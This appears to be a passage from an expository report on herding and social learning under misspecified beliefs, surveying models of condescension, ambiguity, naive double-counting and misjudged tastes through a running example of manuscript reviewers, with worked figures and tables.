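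Kong, Wang and Wang (2024), in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, consider two experts who forecast probabilities instead of giving verdicts. The experts give too little weight to the prior, which is a way of being open-minded. Someone combines their forecasts without knowing what kind of evidence lies behind them. The combined forecast's worst-case shortfall, compared with a forecast made with that knowledge, is smallest when the experts neglect the prior to some degree.

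Inaccurate priors do not help every group, however. In *Aggregation and influence in teams of imperfect decision makers*, Rhim studies agents who vote at the same time and choose their decision rules to minimize the team's risk. In that model, wrong priors always raise the team's risk. The agents already account for how their votes affect the outcome, so there is no selfish behavior for a wrong prior to correct.

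### What a planner has to know

Agents who minimize their own expected losses have no reason to adopt the priors that suit the decider. Someone else has to choose these priors, and with few agents the best choice depends on the true prior, p0. A small error in estimating p0 can make the chosen priors worse than accurate ones. Suppose an editor believes that 30% of manuscripts are unsound and arranges for two reviewers to have priors of 0.38 and 0.23. If the true share is below about 25%, the decider makes more mistakes than if both reviewers had started from 0.3. The editor can do without the true prior only when there are many parallel advisers, because the best prior is then nearly the same for every p0.

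Seo and colleagues suggest that an organizer could deliberately misinform the agents, for example by giving people who label data a biased set of examples. Each agent would still believe it was making its own best decision. But deception is unnecessary if the adviser is willing to help, because changing how heavily the adviser weighs each kind of error has the same effect as changing the prior. An adviser who knows that p0 is 0.3, and treats accepting an unsound manuscript as 1.43 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, uses the same threshold of 0.01 as one who believes that p0 is 0.38.

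An editor who can speak openly to both reviewers has even better options. If the editor tells the decider how the adviser's threshold was set, the decider no longer needs an inaccurate prior. If the adviser can pass on the signal itself instead of a verdict, the decider's error rate falls to 20.4%. That improvement is about six times as large as the one from the best pair of inaccurate priors.

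## Misjudging how good other people's information is

Projecting reviewers think everyone else reads manuscripts as well as they do. Condescending reviewers underrate their colleagues' signals but read their own correctly. In *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues prove that a little condescension helps a long line of reviewers. Too much condescension stops the line from learning, and so does overrating colleagues' signals by any amount.

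All the agents in the model hold the same wrong belief about how informative everyone else's signals are, know that they all hold it, and never revise it.

Arieli and colleagues measure the error by comparing two tail exponents, α and α̃. The true exponent is α, where F(x), the distribution in Rosenberg and Vieille's criterion, behaves like x^α near zero. A higher α means that very strong evidence is rarer. Reviewers attribute the exponent α̃ to everyone else, and condescending reviewers have α̃ above α. If α̃ is below α, a wrong herd can last forever. If α̃ exceeds α by more than 0 but less than 1, learning is both asymptotic and efficient. If α̃ exceeds α by 1 or more, both verdicts recur forever.

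Reviewers with correct beliefs learn efficiently only if α is below 1, while mildly condescending reviewers learn efficiently for any α, even when strong evidence is extremely rare. Each condescending reviewer would make better decisions by correctly judging how good the others' information is, but their mistakes make their verdicts more informative to later reviewers.

This definition of condescension is narrower than the everyday one because it concerns only how often others receive near-conclusive evidence, not how often they are right. A reviewer who overrates colleagues' everyday accuracy still counts as condescending if they underestimate how often those colleagues receive near-conclusive evidence.

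### Where the boundaries come from

Suppose every reviewer so far has accepted the manuscript, and let O be the public odds that it is sound, as the reviewers calculate them. Another acceptance raises log O by roughly the probability they assign to the latest reviewer rejecting an unsound manuscript. This probability is proportional to O^(−α̃), so each acceptance adds a roughly constant amount to O^α̃, and after n acceptances the odds have grown in proportion to n^(1/α̃).

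The next reviewer's chance of dissenting depends on the true exponent, α. If the manuscript is unsound, the chance is proportional to O^(−α), and so to n^(−α/α̃). If the manuscript is sound, a signal strong enough to overturn odds of O is rarer by a factor of about O, so the chance is proportional to n^(−(α+1)/α̃).

A run can last forever only if these chances have a finite sum, which requires the exponent on n to be below −1. Wrong runs can therefore last forever when α̃ < α, and correct runs when α̃ < α + 1. When α̃ is between α and α + 1, every wrong run ends but correct runs can last forever. The table shows what happens when the true exponent is 1.

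| Exponent attributed to others | Chance of dissent from a wrong run | Chance of dissent from a correct run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | n^(−2) | n^(−4) | Wrong herds can last |
| 1 (correct) | n^(−1) | n^(−2) | Asymptotic but inefficient learning |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.67) | n^(−1.33) | Efficient learning |
| 3 | n^(−0.33) | n^(−0.67) | No herd lasts |

Learning is efficient in the middle range because long wrong runs are very rare. The chance that a wrong run reaches length n falls like exp(−cn^(1−α/α̃)) for some constant c, so its expected length is finite. The overturning principle still holds for these reviewers, so a correct herd has a fixed minimum chance of starting whenever a wrong run ends, as in the argument about projection. The expected number of wrong runs is therefore finite too.

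When the two exponents are equal, the chance of dissent from a wrong run is about k/n for a constant k, and the run's expected length is finite only if k is above 1. Correct beliefs give k = 1/α, which agrees with Rosenberg and Vieille's criterion. Reviewers who have the right exponent but underestimate how common strong signals are by a constant factor would have a larger k. Arieli and colleagues conjecture that learning in this case can be efficient or inefficient, depending on such details.

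### What the error costs in practice

Suppose reviewers believe that others' signals are uniform (α̃ = 1). The public odds for soundness then rise by 2 with each acceptance in an opening run, to 3, 5, 7 and so on. If the signals really are uniform, every wrong run eventually ends. Suppose instead that r, the probability of soundness given one signal alone, has density 6r(1 − r), so that α = 2 and a reviewer working alone is right 69% of the time instead of 75%. Reviewers who still believe that others' signals are uniform overrate them, and about 13.5% of unsound manuscripts are accepted by every reviewer in an endless line.

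In the reverse error, signals are uniform but reviewers think others have the weaker ones. The gap is exactly 1, which is just enough to break every correct herd. The following figures cover the first ten reviewers.

| | Correct beliefs | Others underrated |
|---|---|---|
| All ten wrong | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| All ten right | 65% | 54% |

Condescension makes unanimous mistakes rarer but isolated dissent from the right answer more common. Correct herds eventually collapse, but so slowly that it hardly matters here. After n correct verdicts in a row, the chance that the next agent dissents is only about 1/(12n), so a long correct run has an even chance of becoming about 4,000 times longer before anyone breaks it. The opposite error, overestimating other people's information, does harm much sooner.

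Brandl and colleagues point out that a planner could make reviewers behave like condescending agents by dictating their decision rules, but choosing what to show them would not be enough.

### A few overconfident people

Condescension affects everyone in the line equally. *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) studies groups in which only some members are overconfident. These "entrepreneurs" give too much weight to their own signals, so their decisions reveal private information that a herd would otherwise hide. They also make more mistakes. The best share of entrepreneurs for the group depends on its size, how overconfident they are and how accurate the signals are.

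Bernardo and Welch argue that overconfidence persists, although it harms the people who have it, because groups with some overconfident entrepreneurs do better than groups with none. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) distinguishes modestly overconfident people, who still give some weight to earlier decisions, from extremely overconfident people, who act only on their own signals.

To see the trade-off in the extreme version, suppose that in the 70% model one reviewer in ten, at random, is an entrepreneur who always follows their own signal, and everyone knows who the entrepreneurs are. In a wrong cascade that starts with a lead of two verdicts, it takes on average 2.5 entrepreneurs' signals, or about 25 reviewers, to reduce the lead to one, at which point ordinary reviewers start using their own signals again. In the long run, the ordinary reviewers are almost always right and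 the entrepreneurs are wrong 30% of the time, so 3% of all verdicts are wrong, compared with 15.5% in a line without entrepreneurs. A panel of five would gain little, because it would usually finish before an entrepreneur could correct a cascade.

Bernardo and Welch relied mainly on numerical analysis. Both they and Arieli and colleagues find that moderately underweighting others' information helps the group, but that underweighting it too much does harm, in different ways in the two models. In the 70% model, a line made up only of extreme entrepreneurs would never herd, and 30% of its decisions would be wrong no matter how long the line grew. With too much condescension, errors may keep getting rarer but never stop.

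### Gaussian signals have no safe margin

The condescension theorem doesn't cover Gaussian signals, because no finite α describes their tails, but the same steps still show what to expect. The derivation below is heuristic and is this report's own. It assumes an even prior, equal costs and a true noise level of σ² for everyone. Each reviewer knows their own noise level but believes everyone else's is s².

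Let x be the public log odds for soundness after a run of n acceptances. Reviewers update as if the others had noise level s², so x grows as it would in a line where that was true. By Hann-Caruthers and colleagues' formula, this gives

x ≈ (√2/s) × √(log n)

The next reviewer rejects only if their signal is below 1/2 − σ²x. For large x, the chance of this falls roughly like exp(−σ²x²/2). Putting in the value of x gives

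chance of dissent ≈ n^(−(σ/s)²)

If reviewers overestimate others' noise, s is above σ and the power is between −1 and 0. The probabilities of dissent then sum to infinity, so every herd breaks, whether right or wrong. If reviewers underestimate others' noise, the sum is finite and a wrong herd can last forever. Any fixed error that everyone shares, however small, therefore prevents asymptotic learning.

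Mild condescension works with power tails because dissent from a correct run is rarer than dissent from a wrong one by a power of n. With Gaussian signals, dissent from a correct run is rarer only by a factor of about exp(−x), which shrinks more slowly than any power of n because x grows like √(log n). This difference determines the outcome only when s equals σ, in which case correct herds last and wrong ones break.

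Another way to see this is to treat the Gaussian tail as a power tail whose exponent keeps rising. At public log odds x, the true exponent is about σ²x, and the exponent reviewers attribute to others is about s²x. The gap, (s² − σ²)x, eventually exceeds 1 however small the error is. Until then, a line of reviewers who slightly overrate others' noise behaves like a mildly condescending one.

The table gives exact calculations for a true noise level of 1.

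| Noise level attributed to others | Public odds after ten acceptances | Eleventh rejects an unsound manuscript | Eleventh rejects a sound manuscript | First ten all accept an unsound manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 to 1 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 17.1% |
| 1 (correct) | 8.2 to 1 | 5.4% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 4.4 to 1 | 16.5% | 2.4% | 1.6% |

If reviewers attribute a noise level of 0.5 to each other's information, there is about a 16% chance that every reviewer in an endless line accepts an unsound manuscript. If they attribute a level of 2, a run of ten correct acceptances has only about a 17% chance of reaching a thousand. With correct beliefs, the same run would have about a 91% chance of lasting forever.

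The effects of smaller errors take far longer to appear. Suppose reviewers attribute a noise level of 1.1 to others when the true level is 1. The gap between the exponents reaches 1 only when the public odds reach about 22,000 to 1, which takes about 10²² acceptances in a row. Even then, dissent remains so rare that a run of ten correct verdicts will more likely than not continue for more than 10⁷⁰ further verdicts. For any real group, slightly overestimating others' noise has the benefits of mild condescension and practically none of its eventual harm.

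Underestimating the noise in other people's signals can do more harm than overestimating it. If reviewers attribute a noise level of 0.9 to others, about 1% of unsound manuscripts are accepted by everyone in an endless line. With correct beliefs, this share slowly falls to zero as the line grows. An editor who is unsure how noisy a group's signals are should therefore prefer that its members overestimate the noise in each other's signals, at least if the line is long.

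### Errors about oneself

This problem doesn't arise under projection, because a projecting reviewer assumes that everyone else is as well informed as the reviewer is. A specialist with noise level 0.25 attributes 0.25 to everyone, so the specialist's public log odds grow quickly, but their own signals are also strong enough to overcome larger log odds. For every reviewer, s equals σ whatever the others' real noise levels, and the chance of dissent falls at the same rate as in a line of that reviewer's own type. The earlier argument about projection relies on this.

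What matters is therefore how reviewers compare others with themselves. Reviewers can also misjudge their own signals. If they believe that their own noise level is t² when it is really σ², they reject only when their signal is below 1/2 − t²x. The same heuristic then gives

chance of dissent ≈ n^(−t⁴/(s²σ²))

Overconfident reviewers, who underrate only their own noise, break every herd, as condescending ones do. If reviewers instead make the same mistake about everyone, including themselves, then t equals s, the power is −(s/σ)², and the effects reverse. Underrating the common noise level breaks every herd, and overrating it lets wrong herds last. Telling reviewers that everyone's readings are noisier than they thought could therefore have the opposite effect to telling them that only other people's are.

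The formula also suggests that in a mixed group, a steady share of reviewers who overestimate only others' noise will eventually break every herd, however well the rest judge one another. In a group that mostly underestimates others' noise, a steady share of reviewers with correct beliefs should be enough to end the wrong runs.

### Doubt about others' signals

The reviewers so far have been confident in a single wrong belief. *Sequential Learning under Informational Ambiguity* (Chen, 2026) considers agents who know what their own signals mean but keep a set of possible models of everyone else's. They judge each option by the model that makes it look worst and choose the option whose worst case is best, without assigning probabilities to the models. Economists call this rule max-min expected utility.

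Chen proves that enough ambiguity about others' signals makes people rely less on their own. An information cascade then occurs with probability one, whatever the true signals are like. Even minimal ambiguity can cause cascades when signals are bounded, or wrong herds when they are unbounded.

Chen explains in a poster on the same work why worst-case thinking favors following the herd. In a simplified version, three reviewers have accepted a manuscript, and the fourth has a negative signal that is right 70% of the time. The fourth reviewer thinks the earlier verdicts might be worthless, or each might reflect an independent signal as good as their own.

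In the worst case for accepting, the earlier verdicts are worthless and the manuscript has a 30% chance of being sound. In the worst case for rejecting, all three verdicts were informative and the manuscript has only a 15.5% chance of being unsound. The reviewer therefore accepts. A longer run of acceptances would lower the worst-case figure for rejecting, to 0.05% after ten, but the figure for accepting would stay at 30%.

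In log odds, this rule means acting on the midpoint between the most optimistic and the most pessimistic model. Chen's 2025 supplement uses the rule to extend the condescension results. Suppose agents consider finitely many models, each with a different tail exponent. They learn the truth if and only if every exponent is at least the true α and at least one is below α + 1. A wrong herd can last forever if any exponent is below α, and decisions never settle if all are α + 1 or more.

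The asymmetry comes from the growth of the log odds during a run. The model with the lowest exponent gives each new verdict the most weight, so its contribution becomes much larger than the others' as the run continues. Considering that colleagues might be worse informed than they really are does no harm, as long as some model in the set is reasonably close to the truth. But if a reviewer merely considers that colleagues might be better informed than they really are, wrong herds can last, even if the set includes the correct model.

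The harmless type of doubt may even help. If the correct model has the lowest exponent in the set, taking the midpoint roughly halves the growth of the log odds. By the same heuristic as before, this doubles k, the constant that governs dissent from a wrong run, from 1/α to 2/α. Learning should then be efficient whenever α is below 2, which includes uniform signals. For Gaussian signals, the previous derivation suggests that the lowest noise level a reviewer considers possible replaces s². Here too, the full effect of a slight doubt would appear only in a very long line.

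Chen's results depend on agents never dropping a model from the set. Agents update their beliefs within each model but keep even the models that fit the observed decisions badly. A Bayesian with a prior over the models would give those models less and less weight, so this is a strong assumption for long records. It is more plausible for a short panel, where a few verdicts can't rule out many models.

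The agents' choices also depend on which options they have. Suppose reviewers could give a middling verdict, such as asking for revisions, which has a moderate payoff in either state. If they consider all models possible, they end up choosing the option with the highest guaranteed payoff, whatever their signals are. Agents who judge options by their best case would instead settle on the most extreme verdicts. If agents have only two options but can hedge by tossing a coin, and they consider every model within the true limits on signal strength, they all end up tossing the coin. Half of them then choose each option forever, which an observer might mistake for a difference of opinion, although their decisions no longer reveal any information.

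### When the whole source may be useless

A group may doubt whether its members have any useful information. For example, the reviewers might all rely on the same checklist without knowing whether it is related to soundness. Huang (2024), in *Learning About Informativeness*, asks whether someone who sees only the verdicts can eventually learn if the source is informative. In the model, the source is either informative for everyone or useless for everyone, and the agents weigh the two possibilities by Bayes' rule.

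Anyone who saw the signals directly would eventually learn which source it is, because the two sources produce different distributions. Verdicts are harder to interpret, partly because each depends on earlier ones. Suppose both states are equally likely and the two errors are equally bad. Agents then always act as if the source were informative, because if it is useless, either verdict is equally good and following the signal does no harm. If the source is informative and signals are unbounded, they end up right. If it is useless, their verdicts may or may not settle. Huang proves that the observer can learn which source it is if and only if agents' verdicts never settle when the source is useless.

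In the Gaussian case, let informative signals equal H plus noise of variance σ², and let useless signals have variance τ² and a mean between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on H. The observer learns whether the source is informative if and only if τ² is greater than σ². The heuristic for a run explains why. Agents interpret useless signals as if they had variance σ², so after n equal verdicts the chance of dissent is roughly n^(−(σ/τ)²). If τ² is greater than σ², agents keep mistaking noise for strong evidence and never stop disagreeing. If τ² is less than σ², they can settle on a verdict even though their signals carry no information about H.

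At equal variances, the power is −1, so the smaller factors determine whether a run lasts. A useless signal with a mean above 0 is less likely to break a run of acceptances than a signal about an unsound manuscript would be, and this difference is enough for the run to last. The same holds for runs of rejections when the mean is below 1. Huang proves that learning about the source fails in this case.

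Huang also simulated both cases 1,000 times. On the scale used here, the informative source had a noise level of 0.5, and the useless one had a variance of either 0.75 or 0.25. When the variance was 0.75, the observer's average belief that the source was informative had fallen to about 0.3 after 60 verdicts. When it was 0.25, the average belief levelled off near 0.48 after about 20 verdicts, so the observer learned almost nothing from further verdicts.

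If the source is informative but the observer can't confirm this, everyone eventually chooses correctly, but the public belief never reaches certainty because a useless source could have produced the same agreement. For the same reason, lasting agreement is poor evidence that a shared method works.

These results require the two states to be equally likely at the outset. If one is more likely, agents who come to suspect that the source is useless choose the verdict that the prior favors, and may ignore even extreme signals. Their verdicts then reveal nothing more about the source. Huang proves that, with any uneven prior, the observer remains unsure with positive probability, and that agents may settle on the wrong verdict even when the source is informative and signals are unbounded. Unequal costs shift decisions in the same way as an uneven prior, so they should create the same problem.

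A slightly uneven prior does little practical damage. If useless signals are more spread out than informative ones and the prior is close enough to even, the observer can still reach any chosen level of accuracy with high probability after enough verdicts.

Huang's observer concludes from endless disagreement that the source is useless, but this inference is valid only if the agents correctly judge how noisy one another's information is. Reviewers with good information would also keep disagreeing if they greatly overestimated one another's noise. An editor who doesn't know how much reviewers trust their colleagues' information could therefore blame the disagreement on a sound checklist and discard it.

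## Misjudging how others reason and what they want

A reviewer can know exactly how well each colleague reads a manuscript and still misunderstand how colleagues reach their verdicts. A natural mistake is to forget that the colleagues were also watching one another. In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) study people who make this mistake and treat each earlier decision as if it reflected only the decision-maker's private signal.

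### Counting the same signal many times

In their model, each agent announces a probability instead of choosing between two options. This makes correct reasoning easy. The third reviewer's probability already contains the first three signals, so the fourth only has to add its own. A naive fourth reviewer adds up all three earlier announcements as well. If e_n is the evidence in reviewer n's signal, in log odds, and the prior is even, naive reviewers announce

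- reviewer 1: e_1
- reviewer 2: e_1 + e_2
- reviewer 3: 2e_1 + e_2 + e_3
- reviewer 4: 4e_1 + 2e_2 + e_3 + e_4

The fourth reviewer counts the first signal four times, once from the first announcement, once from the second and twice from the third. The weights on early signals keep doubling. From the second reviewer on, the first signal weighs as much as all the others combined.

Suppose the first two signals each favor soundness by 2 to 1, and every later one favors unsoundness by 2 to 1.

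| Reviewer | Own signal favors | Odds of soundness, correct reasoning | Odds of soundness, naive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | Sound | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | Unsound | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 4 | Unsound | 1 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 5 | Unsound | 1 to 2 | 256 to 1 |

The naive log odds roughly double at each step, so the signal strength needed to reverse them doubles too. Eyster and Rabin prove that naive agents can become certain of the wrong state even when signals are unbounded and everyone announces an exact belief. Either condition alone guarantees that agents who reason correctly learn the truth.

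They simulated this with the uniform signals described earlier, which are right 75% of the time. By the tenth agent, about 11% of naive lines gave the true state a probability of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of lines that reasoned correctly. Naive agents approach complete certainty and are still wrong about one time in nine, whereas a correct Bayesian with an even prior can be at least 99% sure of the wrong state no more than once in 99 times.

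Watching others can therefore leave naive agents worse off than learning nothing. If an agent's loss is the fourth power of the distance between its announcement and the truth, naive agents' loss averages about 0.11 in the long run, compared with 0.06 for someone who always announces 50%. If the loss is the squared distance, which penalizes overconfidence less, naive agents still gain from watching. Eyster and Rabin also consider three people who take turns forever and get a new signal each time. Each would learn the truth by ignoring the other two, but if they watch one another, all three can become certain of a falsehood.

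When reviewers see only verdicts, double counting doesn't change any verdicts in the 70% model, because reviewers still start to ignore their signals at a lead of two. But it does make the herd much harder to break. A single published signal against the majority makes correct reasoners use their own signals again, but after ten acceptances, naive reviewers would need nine such signals.

With Gaussian signals, the verdicts change too. At noise level 1, a naive reviewer treats every acceptance as 2.2-to-1 evidence of soundness, so ten in a row give odds of about 3,200 to 1 instead of the correct 8.2 to 1. A rejection by the eleventh reviewer then lowers the odds only to about 1,400 to 1, when it should bring them below 1 to 1. The overturning principle no longer holds, and about 22% of naive lines settle permanently on the wrong verdict, compared with a 31% error rate for a reviewer working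 alone.

Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) doubt that real people could fully discount the redundancy in a crowd's actions. They cite work by Eyster and Rabin showing that rational people should limit how much they imitate others, and should often do the opposite of what some earlier people did.

### Misjudging who saw the record

Bohren (2016), in *Informational herding with model misspecification*, studies agents who misjudge how many others see earlier decisions. This is a milder error than assuming that nobody else looks at them, which few people would do. A share π of agents see the earlier decisions, and the rest rely on their own signals. Those who see the decisions believe that the share is π̂.

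If π̂ is far enough below π, wrong herds can last forever, because agents mistake copied decisions for new evidence. If π̂ is far enough above π, beliefs never settle, because agents dismiss most of the majority's decisions as copying and give too much weight to dissent. Agents learn the truth when π̂ falls in the range between these two cases, which always includes the correct value.

In the 70% model with π = 80%, this range runs from about 71% to 87%. The reason can be seen in the case where everyone who sees the record is accepting a manuscript. The only rejections then come from reviewers who judge alone, so each rejection favors unsoundness by 7 to 3 whatever π̂ is, but the weight of an acceptance depends on π̂. The table gives the average change in the log odds of soundness over 100 verdicts.

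| Believed share who see the record | If the manuscript is unsound | If the manuscript is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +11.2 | +20.1 |
| 80% (correct) | −4.2 | +3.3 |
| 95% | −10.1 | −3.2 |

Of the beliefs in the table, only correct ones make wrong herds collapse and correct herds last. At 50%, wrong herds also last because they make reviewers more confident, and at 95%, correct herds also cause their own collapse.

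Wrong herds are impossible at any π̂ if enough reviewers judge alone. In the 70% model this takes a little over 71% of them.

The direction of the error also determines how an authority should intervene. Bohren's example is a herd of parents who refuse vaccines. If parents underestimate how much others are copying, a health agency should publish its evidence early, before beliefs become entrenched, and can stop once a correct herd has formed. If they overestimate copying, the agency has to keep publishing, because a correct herd will break up if it stops.

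### Several wrong models at once

Bohren's agents all make the same mistake, while Bohren and Hauser's framework allows several types of agent, each with its own wrong model of the signals or of the other types. In their framework, all types may become certain of the truth, all may become certain of the wrong state, or different types may become certain of different states. Beliefs may also cycle without settling, or settle for some types but not others.

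Bohren and Hauser classify these outcomes with the same calculation as in the table above. Take a candidate outcome, such as every type being certain that the manuscript is sound, and work out how often each verdict v would then occur. For each type i, the average movement in log odds per verdict is

M_i = Σ_v P(v) × log( P_i(v | H = 1) / P_i(v | H = 0) )

where P(v) is the actual frequency of the verdict and P_i is the frequency that type i expects. If M_i is positive, the verdicts push type i towards soundness. An outcome can last if every type is pushed towards the state it is already certain of. With one type, beliefs cycle forever if neither certainty can last. Lasting disagreement has to meet the same condition, and it then occurs with positive probability if some sequence of verdicts can also drive the types' beliefs apart in the first place.

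Partisan bias is one example. Suppose reviewers slant their own signals towards soundness, so that a signal which should give a probability r that a manuscript is sound seems to give r^ν, with ν below 1. They don't notice this bias in themselves or in others. With uniform signals and half of the reviewers judging alone, reviewers still learn that an unsound manuscript is unsound if ν is above 0.60. Between 0.53 and 0.60 their beliefs never settle, and below 0.53 they become certain that it is sound. Reviewers read a neutral signal as a 66% chance of soundness at the upper boundary and 69% at the lower one, so a small increase in bias can turn correct learning into certainty of the wrong answer.

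Lasting disagreement can arise even when everyone sees the same record. Suppose most reviewers judge alone and accept 75% of sound manuscripts and 25% of unsound ones. One small group of observers thinks these reviewers are strict and accept only 30% of sound manuscripts and 5% of unsound ones. Another thinks they are lenient and accept 95% and 70%. If a manuscript is unsound, 25% of verdicts are acceptances. The first group concludes that the manuscript is sound because this rate is much too high for an unsound one, while the second concludes that it is unsound because the rate is much too low for a sound one. If the manuscript is sound, 75% of verdicts are acceptances, and each group reaches the same conclusion as before. In both cases, more verdicts make each group more certain.

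### When small errors are harmless

Bohren and Hauser's robustness result follows from the signs of these average movements. If agents' models are correct, every movement is towards the truth, and introducing a small enough error into the models doesn't reverse any of them. The theorem requires reviewers who judge alone, or some other source of decisions that stay informative, because otherwise the movements would shrink to zero as beliefs become extreme.

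As the share of reviewers who judge alone falls to zero, so does the error, in percentage points, that the others can make in estimating that share and still learn. In the 70% model, when 20% of reviewers judge alone, the others learn as long as their estimate is between about 13% and 29%. When 5% judge alone, the range is 3.2% to 7.4%. In both cases the estimate can be about a third too low or half too high.

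*Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) shows that even tiny errors about other people's tastes can prevent learning. In the model, people try to learn a state that can take any value in a range, such as a product's quality. Each person gets one private signal at the start, then sees one randomly selected person's choice each round. Choices depend on beliefs about quality and on personal taste. If people know how tastes are distributed, they learn the true quality. But for any quality level, there is an arbitrarily small error about the distribution of tastes that makes everyone become certain of that level, whatever the true quality is.

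For example, suppose that 2% of people are paid to recommend every product, but everyone thinks the figure is 1%. A product's quality is the share of genuine customers who would recommend it if they knew its quality, and it lies between 0.1 and 0.9. In a simplified version where people see the share recommending in each round, suppose they start with a belief close to the true quality, say 0.3. They expect 30.7% to recommend the product but see 31.4%. They can explain the gap only by concluding that quality is slightly higher, about 0.307. Genuine customers then recommend the product a little more often, so the share is again higher than people expected. After about 190 rounds, everyone believes that quality is 0.9, and they would have reached that belief from any starting point.

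Frick and colleagues call this decoupling. Once private signals have lost their influence, people's choices depend on the true quality only through their beliefs about it. Beliefs can settle only where the expected share of recommendations equals the actual share, and this condition does not involve the true quality.

The range of possible states explains much of the contrast with Bohren and Hauser. If the product's quality could only be 0.3 or 0.6, people would expect 30.7% or 60.4% to recommend it, respectively. A share of 31.4% is far closer to the first, so they would keep the right belief. Frick and colleagues prove that a small enough error is harmless with any finite number of states, but the more states there are, the smaller the error must be. They therefore suggest that a consumer agency might do better to publish a rough rating than a precise one.

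The other difference is the supply of fresh information. Without decisions that stay informative, sequential learning can be fragile too.

This can happen in the Gaussian line with two states. Suppose reviewers all have even priors and equal costs, but each believes the others are stricter by an amount d in log odds. Once a run of acceptances has brought the public log odds to x, they overestimate the chance of dissent by a factor of roughly exp(σ²dx), so they give too much weight to each further acceptance. The heuristic used for misjudged noise levels suggests that a wrong run of acceptances then lasts forever with positive probability, however small d is.

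The size of d still matters in practice. If reviewers at noise level 1 believe the others start out 70% sure that a manuscript is unsound (q = 0.7), when everyone actually starts from 50%, the first ten all accept an unsound manuscript about 20% of the time, compared with 6.6% under correct beliefs. But as d shrinks, the chance of a permanent wrong herd falls roughly like exp(−1/(σ²d)), which for d = 0.1 is less than one in 20,000. So with two states, a slight misjudgment of colleagues' standards matters for the theorem but is very unlikely to trap a panel in a permanent wrong herd. With a continuous state, a slight error can mislead people every time, although they may need many rounds to drift far from the truth.

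Adding a few better-informed people may not help much. Frick and colleagues find that people who know the true distribution of tastes, and know exactly how many others are mistaken about it, learn the truth and keep the others' beliefs close to it. But if they misjudge the number of mistaken people even slightly, everyone can become certain of the same wrong state.

### Simple rules that learn

Correct Bayesian reasoning requires knowing a lot about other people, but some cruder rules require much less. In *Sequential Naive Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and Mueller-Frank (2021) study agents who know how many earlier agents chose each option but not in what order. Each agent uses the share of earlier acceptances as its prior that the manuscript is sound, then updates on its own signal by Bayes' rule. It accepts with probability equal to its updated belief, so an agent who is 70% sure the manuscript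 is sound accepts it 70% of the time. This is called probability matching.

With this rule, the chance that an agent chooses correctly approaches one, even when signals are bounded. The rule also works when signal quality varies and each agent knows only the quality of their own signal, as long as signals don't become arbitrarily uninformative along the line. No other rule for turning beliefs into decisions achieves this for every kind of signal when agents form their priors this way.

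The rule works because reviewers always accept a sound manuscript at a higher rate than its current share of acceptances. In the 70% model, if half of the verdicts so far are acceptances, the next reviewer accepts a sound manuscript with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Random choices also keep adding some private information to the record, so no cascade can form.

But that reviewer errs 42% of the time, and would err only 30% of the time if it followed its own signal. Improvement is also very slow. In the 70% model, the error rate eventually falls like 1.3/log n, so it is still nearly 10% at the millionth reviewer. Arieli and colleagues define asymptotic learning as an error rate that approaches zero, but here the rate falls so slowly that infinitely many agents still decide wrongly. A panel with few reviewers would do better under almost any sensible rule.

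Naive counting, which treats each earlier choice as independent evidence, does much worse. Arieli and colleagues prove that agents who count this way fail to learn under any decision rule whenever signals are informative but never prove the state outright. After 550 acceptances and 450 rejections, the share rule gives a prior of 55%, while treating each choice as an independent signal that is 70% accurate gives odds of more than 10³⁶ to 1.

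Agents can overweight early signals and still learn if the excess weight grows slowly enough. Bohren describes a model by Guarino and Jehiel in which people know how choices relate to the state overall, but not how those choices depend on private information. The excess weight people put on early signals grows in proportion to time instead of doubling, so later signals can eventually outweigh misleading early ones.

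### When interpretations spread

All of these agents keep their own way of interpreting the evidence. In *Contagious Misinterpretations*, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026) let people pass on their interpretations as well as their beliefs. An interpretation is how likely a person thinks each observation would be if a given hypothesis were true. People repeatedly observe new signals and average their neighbors' beliefs and interpretations, both on a logarithmic scale. Someone may have influence over others' beliefs but not their interpretations, or the reverse.

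Everyone's interpretations of the evidence converge to a common one, which depends on whose interpretations carry the most influence. Beliefs then settle on the hypothesis that best explains all the observations under that interpretation. If everyone interprets the evidence correctly at the start, sharing interpretations can't improve learning, and it can do harm when people observe different kinds of data. If some people misinterpret the evidence, sharing may correct the group's beliefs or mislead the group.

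The two groups who disagreed about how strict reviewers are illustrate both possibilities. Suppose they keep seeing new verdicts on an unsound manuscript. If they share only their beliefs, and the group that thinks reviewers are strict has 90% of the influence over beliefs, everyone becomes certain that the manuscript is sound. If the groups also share interpretations, with equal influence, they come to expect acceptance rates of 74% for sound manuscripts and 26% for unsound ones. These rates are almost exactly right, so everyone learns that the manuscript is unsound.

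Swapping the two kinds of influence reverses the result. When the groups have equal influence over beliefs and don't share interpretations, they reach the right answer. If they also share interpretations, and the group that thinks reviewers are strict has 90% of the influence over interpretations, everyone becomes certain that the unsound manuscript is sound.

Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides assume that people revise their interpretations only through conversation, never by comparing them with the data. An editor who later finds out which manuscripts were sound could check the acceptance rates and would find both groups' figures wrong.

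## How people in experiments weigh others' decisions

Much of the theory depends on whether people give earlier decisions too much weight or too little. Since the 1990s, economists have measured this in laboratory experiments, where they know every subject's private signal and can calculate what each subject should have done.

### The urn experiment

The standard experiment, by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997), turns the binary model into a guessing game. One urn holds mostly balls of one color, and a second urn holds mostly balls of another. The experimenter picks an urn at random, and the subjects try to guess which. Each subject in turn privately sees one ball drawn from the urn, then announces a guess to everyone. In Anderson and Holt's version, the ball matches the urn's majority color two thirds of the time, and six people guess in each sequence.

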